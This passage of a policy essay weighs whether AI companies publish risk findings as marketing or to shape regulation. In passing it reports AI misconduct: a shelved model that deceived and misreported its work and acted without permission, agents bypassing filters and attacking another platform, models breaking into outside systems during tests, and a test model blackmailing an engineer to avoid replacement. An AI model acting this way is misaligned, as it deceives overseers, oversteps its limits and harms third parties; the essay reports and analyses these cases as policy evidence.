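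It is also hard to say what OpenAI stood to gain. It was not trying to attract customers in February 2019, since it had no commercial product until the following year. But it would soon need investors. It set up a for-profit arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The publicity may have helped, but a full release would also have impressed investors by letting anyone see how well the model wrote.

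### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He was writing about academics and journalists who accept a company's claims about its product and then describe the terrible consequences. For example, a start-up might claim that its software can control what people buy, and a critic might warn that it will soon control how they vote, though neither has shown that it can control what people buy. Vinsel thought that critics gain funding and attention this way, and that it draws effort away from the duller problems that technologies really cause.

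Vinsel applied the term to outsiders, but it also suits a company that both promotes a technology's power and warns about it. In 2023, Sam Altman and other industry leaders signed a one-sentence letter saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told CNN that such "imaginary science fiction scenarios" might help companies get away with data theft and exploitative practices for longer. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, told CNN that the motives seemed mixed, and that some executives were probably worried about what they had unleashed.

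Policymakers can guard against criti-hype by checking whether the technology does what both its promoters and its critics assume. They can check a test result this way, but not a general warning about extinction.

### Warnings during a share sale

In 2026, critics linked the warnings to the companies' plans to sell shares. Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, an early step towards an initial public offering (IPO). OpenAI made a similar announcement in early June, according to Daily Sabah. In the same fortnight, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown and released new flagship models, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. Marcus said the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address a public backlash against AI.

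Marcus accused the companies of trying to look responsible, which is almost the opposite of boasting about a dangerous product. His complaint applies more to promises than to test results.

Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst who suggested that calls for caution please investors, also thinks such calls protect the largest companies from competition. In his account in the Los Angeles Times, a company that looks like the safest bet attracts capital and wins deals for computing power from suppliers such as Nvidia and Google, and smaller rivals cannot keep up. This works only while investors think the company is careful, so a report that its safeguards had failed would undermine the strategy.

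Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, suspected a different motive. "Are they generating their own demand for future security products?" he asked a reporter, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). If AI models can attack computer networks, the owners of those networks have a reason to buy AI models for defence. Reporting a danger to create this demand works best when the finding is true, because a customer that buys a model to look for security flaws will soon learn whether it finds any. Exaggerated findings about biological weapons would be harder to catch, since ordinary customers will not test them.

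The companies have replied to some of this. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson for OpenAI, mentioned the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models and said people want to know that AI companies are developing the technology safely.

Anthropic's reply reasonably answers the argument about timing. Amodei signed the extinction letter in 2023, and OpenAI began calling for an international AI authority that year, well before either company filed to sell shares. By June 2026, both companies were releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah. At that pace, a warning issued on any day would fall within about three weeks of a launch. Anthropic's share sale ran from June to November, long enough to overlap with almost anything the company might publish.

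Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential shareholders, is better evidence than the timing. The company has publicly warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the prospectus describes each version of Claude helping to build the next as a "virtuous cycle" that could give the company a competitive advantage. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, says that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public while boasting to investors about the same technology. The marketing charge seems right for this one capability, since Anthropic is selling shares partly by promoting something it calls dangerous.

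The prospectus's treatment of danger fits less well with the charge that AI companies play up danger to attract investors. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and played down the danger "quite a lot". If fear attracted investors, Anthropic should have stressed the danger here. Instead, it promoted the capability and softened the warning, presumably because it expected investors to want the capability but not the warning. Its lawyers may also have insisted on restraint, because companies are liable for misleading statements in a prospectus.

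The warnings were still extreme by the standards of other companies. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, described Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go that far. Its risk section was about 70,000 words long, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing.

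### Costs that companies chose and costs that others imposed

In her 2023 interview, Bender asked why companies that honestly feared extinction did not "just stop". OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026. In September, it paused training of its most advanced models after an agent bypassed its internet filters and contacted a public chatbot, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

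On September 28, news broke that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

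Holding back a model can be good publicity, as it was with GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld because it wrote too convincingly. OpenAI had a much less attractive reason for shelving Astra, which had misreported its work and ignored limits. The timing was also bad for OpenAI, because Anthropic released a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was a limited sacrifice for OpenAI. The company kept the underlying model and planned to train it further for later versions, so it lost time and some sales but not its whole investment. A model that overstates what it has done is also a poor product, and any software company might delay one. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

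Even so, the decision to delay is fairly good evidence that OpenAI believed its own test results, because a delay meets Spence's condition for an informative signal reasonably well. A company that holds back a sound model loses sales and gains only praise, while a company that holds back a faulty one also avoids the complaints and lawsuits that a release might bring.

OpenAI chose to pause, though it did so after accidents and under growing outside pressure. Government officials created further problems for it. A US Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on attacks by "rogue AI" for the week the news about Astra came out. James Uthmeier, the attorney general of Florida, asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. By November, California was suing OpenAI too, according to a post by Senator Bernie Sanders in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential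 risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026). A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

A candid company may be easier to sue than a secretive one, because someone who has to prove that a company knew about a danger can quote its own system cards. The advocacy groups allege that developers *knowingly* built models capable of catastrophic harm, and Sanders used the same word when he described California's case. Being sued doesn't show whether a company is sincere, since companies don't choose to be sued.

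However, much of this trouble comes from what the models did and would have followed no matter who reported it. Some of it began before the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uthmeier first sued OpenAI in June, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. To judge how much an admission hurt a company, an official should count only the harm that silence would have avoided. When a model attacks another company, that harm may be very small, because the victim can report the attack itself.

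Anthropic has also faced consequences for a decision that did not involve a risk finding. It refused to give the Pentagon permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. The dispute is still in the courts, and Anthropic has told investors that it could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. This suggests that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the company reports its test results honestly.

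### The pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Mint. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to take the industry-wide measures alone.

Under its old pledge, Anthropic would have had to stop work if it reported a danger that its safeguards could not handle, while its competitors continued. Such a report would have been strong evidence, because a company has little reason to admit something that hurts it unless it is true. The same report is weaker evidence now because the company can publish it and keep working.

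But a company that must stop when it finds a danger also has a reason not to find one. Its researchers might skip a test or interpret an ambiguous result generously. Removing the pledge weakens that temptation, so Anthropic may now report more of the real dangers. An official should probably give its alarming findings a little less weight than before and worry a little less about dangers it hasn't reported. Anyone who relied on the pledge to keep dangerous models from being built has lost that protection.

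On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He named no test result that would trigger a delay, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has kept the promise.

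The day before, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed a statement calling Anthropic's efforts reckless. The Center for AI Safety, a signatory, titled its announcement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from earlier commitments. This marketing charge is harder to answer than the one about powerful products, because even a humiliating admission can help a company convince people that it is trustworthy. However, a company that published only such admissions would eventually convince people that it was incompetent.

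### Findings that flatter the product

One way to tell whether a finding makes a model look good is to ask whether the company would remove the behaviour if nobody would notice. It would keep the model's ability to find security flaws, since customers pay for that, but it would remove a habit of lying about what work the model has finished.

| Finding | What it implies | Probable commercial effect |
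|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out cyberattacks | It is good at programming and security work | Attracts security teams, though it worries other buyers |
| The model speeds up AI research | The company may pull ahead of its rivals | Appeals to investors |
| The model could help an amateur make a known biological weapon | It knows a lot of biology | Little direct appeal, and the safeguards block some legitimate work |
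| The model misreports its work or exceeds its instructions | Customers cannot leave it unsupervised | Puts off businesses that want to use it as an agent |
| A safety filter did not run | The company was careless | Hard to see any benefit, except a reputation for candour |

Rolfes seems to make a similar distinction. He thinks calls for caution help companies raise money, but in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, he described models going rogue as "a real investment risk". He expected such incidents to create legal liability, raise security costs, slow deployments and damage business customers' trust.

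Some findings can both help and hurt the company. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. This makes the model look capable, because it demonstrates considerable hacking skill, but it also shows that Anthropic had failed to contain its own tests. Under Justice O'Connor's rule, only the containment failure gets the extra credibility of an admission, not the hacking skill or Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

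### The blackmail result

The most famous finding is hard to classify as helping or hurting the company. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 that described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values.

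Anthropic explained that it designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had more choices, it preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a customer would encounter blackmail.

The result made headlines around the world, and a sceptic could point out that a scheming machine sounds impressively clever. Anthropic also kept returning to the subject, whereas a company that was merely embarrassed would have let the story fade. *Agentic Misalignment*, which it published in June 2025, reported similar behaviour in models from several developers. In one version of the scenario, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. That November, Anthropic's staff discussed the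 experiment on the American television programme *60 Minutes*.

On the other hand, Anthropic launched Opus 4 as the world's best coding model and reported the blackmail test only in the system card. Businesses buy such models to work as assistants with access to their email, so a test in which the model blackmailed an employee it was supposed to be helping is very bad advertising. The test was also fairly weak evidence of intelligence, since many models could already read a few messages and work out what an engineer would want to hide.

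Mills reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that its own models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* describes the warning as applying only to future systems, but the 2025 system card supports Mills's account, at least for behaviour in tests.

The finding probably hurt Anthropic with cautious customers, but also drew attention to the company and strengthened its reputation for candour. An official who cannot decide which effect was larger might use the earlier table's row for a 50% chance that alarm sells, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3. But the official does not need to rely much on Anthropic's motives here, because *Agentic Misalignment* came with public code that let outsiders run the scenarios themselves.

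### How customers and investors responded

If disclosing risk findings helped or hurt a company's business, the effect should appear in its sales or share price. No published study appears to isolate the effect of such a disclosure on an AI developer. Researchers had little data to study until November 2026, when Anthropic became the first of the leading companies devoted to AI models to list its shares.

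Investors bought shares in Anthropic's initial public offering despite a prospectus with 93 pages of risks. Anthropic had expected to sell the shares at $70 to $78 each, but priced them at $83 and raised $81.3 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, while the Nasdaq and S&P 500 both fell by more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

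This shows that the warnings did not scare off enough buyers to spoil the sale, but not that they attracted anyone. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and that growth could outweigh a lot of bad news. Investors also already knew about most of the dangers. Amodei had put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and the company had published its findings about blackmail more than a year before. Investors would therefore have settled on any discount or premium for these dangers before the first day of trading.

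The evidence from customers is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when it disclosed the unfiltered contractor chats and raised its rating of misalignment risk, but revenue still grew by about 45% over the three months. The slowdown is weak evidence that the disclosures hurt the company, because none of the causes thezvi gives is a reaction to a risk finding. He attributes it mainly to users' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models.

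Anthropic has told investors that it expects danger to hurt its business. It warned them that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that the perception that its models manipulate people could lead to lawsuits and damage its reputation, even if they caused no harm, according to IBTimes UK. If so, a published finding of manipulation could by itself hurt the company. But the law requires companies to list their risks, and they tend to list everything they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

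Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could run a better test. They could compare the change in Anthropic's share price with the change in the rest of the market on a day when the company published an alarming finding that investors did not expect, and when there was no other important news about it. They would need several such days, some with findings about cyber skill and some with findings about failed safeguards. If the marketing charge is right, investors should welcome the cyber findings, but it gives little reason to expect them to welcome the others.

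## The charge that risk findings are meant to win favourable regulation

Some critics think companies publish risk findings mainly to influence governments. They say a company that reports a danger hopes for rules that it can afford to follow but its competitors cannot. They usually call this regulatory capture.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want to use the government's coercive power to obtain subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitute products or keep out new competitors. Stigler thought influential firms would usually choose barriers against competitors over cash. He wrote that American quotas on imported oil cost the country at least $5 billion a year. The industry would have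 found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, but refiners would have had to share it with every new firm that entered the business.

Stigler used the details of a rule to work out who benefited from it. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. The railways' interests could explain the difference, because only a truck that ran between stations competed with trains. Concern for the roads can't explain it, because a truck does the same damage whichever stations it serves. A provision like this, which protects someone and has no plausible public purpose, is better evidence of capture than a company's enthusiasm for a law.

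Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. An essay on ProMarket objects to his words "as a rule" as an overstatement. Stigler himself mentioned exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, gives a more recent definition of capture, adapted from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and others. It requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, and industry influence that caused it. A company has not captured anyone if it lobbies successfully for a good rule, or if it benefits from a bad rule it had no part in. The bad outcome can be a rule that is too weak, or no rule at all. Someone who accuses an AI company of capture therefore has to identify a policy, explain why it is bad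 for the public, and show that the company wanted it.

Some rules protect the public and also help large firms. The economist Sam Peltzman cites the US requirement that drug companies prove new drugs safe and effective, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large, established firms can afford the trials far more easily than small ones. Whether such a rule counts as capture depends on whether the added safety is worth the lost competition.

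### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how self-interested and sincere people can support the same rule. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared he would get rid of them. He compared this to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed the legal competition for a day.

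Dwight Lee writes in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get the laws passed. They needed the Baptists, whose motives were moral.

The bootleggers' profits don't affect whether Sunday drinking is harmful. The bootleggers also don't have to invent evidence, because the Baptists already believe it is harmful and will argue for the law themselves. An AI company may employ both kinds of people. A researcher who is afraid of a model and a lobbyist who sees an advantage in new rules could both want to publish the same test result. An official who discovers the lobbyist's motive therefore learns very little about the test.

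The official does have reason to read the resulting bill closely. Baptists and bootleggers both want the bars closed, but only the Baptists would want the police to go after illegal stills. If the bootleggers help write the law, it may not cover stills.

### Who makes the charge

In October 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Dave Lee's *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Clark describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy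 Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had supported a California law only because Congress had made no progress. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. According to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025), Amodei published a statement a week later to correct what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions.

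Most people in this dispute had interests of their own. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", said his investment firm owned a stake in it. Sacks wanted fewer state laws. The White House later planned an executive order to block them, which would give Sacks a part in recommending a federal replacement, according to Drew, a reporter for The Information. Wei and colleagues note that companies often seem to serve their own interests when they allege regulatory capture. These interests don't refute Sacks's charge or Anthropic's findings.

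Clark's essay was a general warning, so even if Sacks was right about its purpose, that would not cast doubt on any test. A month later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked a specific finding. Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a cyberattack that ran with almost no human oversight. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. He accused companies such as Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Meta was then the best-known American developer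 of such models.

This finding was awkward to publish if Anthropic wanted to discredit open models, because the attackers had used Anthropic's own closed model. Anthropic could still argue that it was able to monitor its users and shut the attackers out, which a developer cannot do once people have downloaded its model. The Stack reports a more useful criticism from a security consultant, who complained that Anthropic had not given defenders any technical traces of the attack to look for in their own networks. The complaint was fair whatever Anthropic's motives were, and the company could answer it by publishing the traces.

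Sacks had left his White House post by August 2026, when he repeated the charge on a podcast he co-hosts. He wrote afterwards that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. In his view, models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without such limits (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. He said many of the rules it supported exempted companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or applied only to the most advanced models. He thought it was too simple to treat all regulation as either regulatory capture or a check on corporate power, because its effect depends on what the rules contain.

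Two Republican senators made a similar charge in September 2026. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Raw Story that he had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking", the economists' term for using politics to gain income without producing more. He imagined giant companies pleading, "please put the government in charge of everything and lock us into market dominance". Rick Scott said people had often asked him to regulate them when he was governor of Florida, and that the request always meant "I don't want any competition".

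### From motive to exaggeration

None of these critics sets out the whole argument, but it seems to have four steps:

1. The rules a company wants would burden its rivals more than itself.
2. The company knows this.
3. It publishes risk findings to help bring the rules about.
4. Its findings therefore exaggerate the danger.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. A company with this plan would be as willing to publish a true finding as a false one, and should prefer the true one because it would hold up if a legislator asked other experts about it. To conclude that the company exaggerated, critics must also claim that the truth was not alarming enough to win the rules and that the company expected to get away with embellishing it. The second claim is much more plausible for some findings than for others. The victims of a real cyberattack can contradict a company that exaggerates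 it, but few outsiders can contradict test results from a model that only the company has.

A motive to seek regulation should still lower an official's confidence somewhat. Like a motive to advertise, it makes false alarms more likely, but only those that support the rules the company wants. If a company is lobbying for limits on open models, an official should be more careful with its findings about them. The lobbying gives the official no reason to doubt the company's report that one of its own safety filters failed to run.

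Because of this motive, officials also have reason to ask why the company studied one danger and not another. The company might look hardest for dangers whose remedies suit it, and it could do so without publishing any false results.

Policymakers should be most suspicious when a company moves from a finding to a recommendation. Suppose a developer shows that its model can help an amateur make a known biological weapon. Legislators could respond by making companies publish their tests, holding them liable for accidents, requiring a licence to train large models or banning downloads of the most capable ones. These options would affect competitors very differently, and the test result is not evidence for one over another.

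Anthropic has used findings to argue for rules. In a June 2025 essay in the New York Times, Amodei described an internal evaluation of the company's newest model while urging Congress to require transparency from AI companies and reject a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. So the third step is true in at least this case. But whether companies should have to disclose their tests depends mostly on what they would otherwise hide, and an evaluation of one model can't settle that. A member of Congress could have voted for the freeze or for transparency whether or not they believed the evaluation.

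### Whom the rules would burden

The first step, about the burden on rivals, is easier to check than anyone's motives, because legislators publish their bills and companies take positions on them. In 2025, some of the largest AI companies tried to use a federal tax bill to override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the override (Albergotti 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*), and the Senate removed it at the last minute.

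That September, California's legislature passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety information and protects whistleblowers. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that AI companies opposed the bill because they saw it as a first step towards heavier rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic was the only major developer to support it. OpenAI said that it could "live with" the law, but said so only after it had passed.

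SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, and Illinois's SB 315 has the same threshold. This is a good answer to Sacks's claim about start-ups, since a rule does little harm to companies it doesn't cover. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic was generous, because legislators may have insisted on an exemption anyway. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%.

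Compliance costs could, however, put large rivals at a disadvantage if they earn less than Anthropic. If complying with a law cost every covered company $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance. For Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, the figure would be about 0.03%, so the smaller company's costs would be more than 60 times as high relative to revenue.

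When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids further spending while its competitors have to catch up.

The advantage from a law like SB 53 is probably small. A think-tank economist told the same researchers that the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A company that can pay for such a run can afford to publish a safety report. Government approval would be a greater burden, since a delay of several months could cost far more than any paperwork. But Anthropic would also have to wait in Sacks's queue, and it would have a lot to lose because it releases models often.

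The rules Anthropic supports could hurt developers of open models most. Even without mentioning open models, a law could require developers to monitor customers for misuse or to withdraw a model found to be dangerous. Anthropic could practically comply, but it would be nearly impossible for a company whose model thousands of people had already downloaded. Amodei said in August 2026 that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models", and officials can hold him to that by checking what each bill would require of developers once their models have been downloaded.

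Other developers' behaviour fits poorly with the idea that the industry reports the dangers of its models to attract regulation. OpenAI also reports dangerous capabilities in its system cards, but it did not support SB 53 while legislators were debating it. Its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". Wei and colleagues write that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

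The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were also more worried about weak rules than strict ones. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three interviews touched on companies using policy to hold back competitors. These views are somewhat dated. One expert thought AI companies were not trying to build barriers through regulation because they had not yet made their products into successful businesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since done so.

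### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's own proposal shows its preferences more clearly than its support for other people's bills does. On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that the company had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft law. The draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had evaded its developer's control.

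Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits. The Pentagon banned the company in February 2026, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But the limits also have a reasonable public purpose, because a judge could stop officials from punishing a company for political reasons. They are therefore weaker evidence of capture than the Texas truck rule.

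The most disputed provision would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of serious incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthropic had supported some of the same kinds of rules in SB 53 a year earlier. The draft would replace the state and local rules with federal requirements, including transparency reports for new models and incident reports to the Commerce Department. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made a case for a single standard that has nothing to do with Anthropic, arguing in 2025 that it would benefit smaller companies.

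Anthropic's earlier statements allowed for a federal override of state laws. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (The Straits Times) quotes the company as writing that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with these statements only if it meets Anthropic's own standard for a federal law.

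Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. He had earlier considered another bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

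Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) was harsher. It objected that the draft would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that it left out harms such as fraud. The magazine also reported that Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. According to Gold's *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026), the company was "on the defensive" within days.

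These critics think Anthropic wants too little regulation, while Sacks and Cruz think it wants too much. A company that wanted strict rules for its rivals would gain by exaggerating danger, but one that wanted to keep the government from blocking its own models would gain by reporting that they fell just short of the legal threshold. Under Anthropic's draft, a finding that a model posed no imminent risk of catastrophe could be worth billions of dollars to its developer. Officials who share the suspicions of the draft's critics should therefore look hardest at reassuring findings, such as the conclusion that Opus 5.5 does not reach the higher weapons threshold.

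A company could also emphasise the dangers of AI in general to persuade Congress to pass its bill, then play down the dangers of its own models to avoid being covered by it. This plan would be more coherent than the one Sacks describes, but publishing system cards full of admissions about those models would work against it.

### The complaint that catastrophe crowds out other harms

Other critics think talk of catastrophe helps companies avoid regulation. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, whose American executives decided in 1953 to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who writes for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives distract politicians from the harm their products already do, such as discrimination and deepfakes,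 by warning that future systems could destroy civilisation. He says these warnings make present problems look small and suggest that only the companies can control what they have made. He doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more probably noticed that the story worked.

Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In September 2023, while the law was being negotiated, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

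This sequence doesn't show that the warning caused the change, and the companies were using other arguments at the time. Wei and colleagues describe how Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision exempting the company from the Act's requirements. They also report that lobbyists in Europe appealed to national interests to win better terms for local companies, an argument Mistral could make without mentioning extinction. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, with rules for present-day uses such as software that screens job applicants.

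Kayser-Bril has a stronger case about which subjects get attention. In 15 of 17 interviews, experts told Wei and colleagues that agenda-setting was an important way for AI companies to influence policy. One AI ethics researcher said an outsized focus on generating text and images meant that uses in policing, the military and surveillance were ignored. Anthropic's draft bill could have a similar effect, because it would let the government block a model over three kinds of catastrophe but not over fraud. However, the bill's override of state law reportedly covers only disclosure, audits and incident reports, so states could apparently still pass laws against AI fraud.

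Kayser-Bril says executives' warnings rely more on films such as *The Terminator* than on facts. That may be a fair description of some of the open letters of 2023, but not of a test result or a report of a real intrusion. His complaint gives officials little reason to disbelieve a finding about biological weapons, but it is a reason to ask what the same company has measured about discrimination, and to pay someone else to measure it if the company hasn't.

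Policymakers may also tire of warnings. Congress has not passed a federal AI law after more than three years of warnings from the companies' leaders, and some members no longer take the warnings at face value. If a company brings Scott a well-tested finding and asks for a new law in the same meeting, he may dismiss both.

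## What admissions leave out: silence, delay and reassurance

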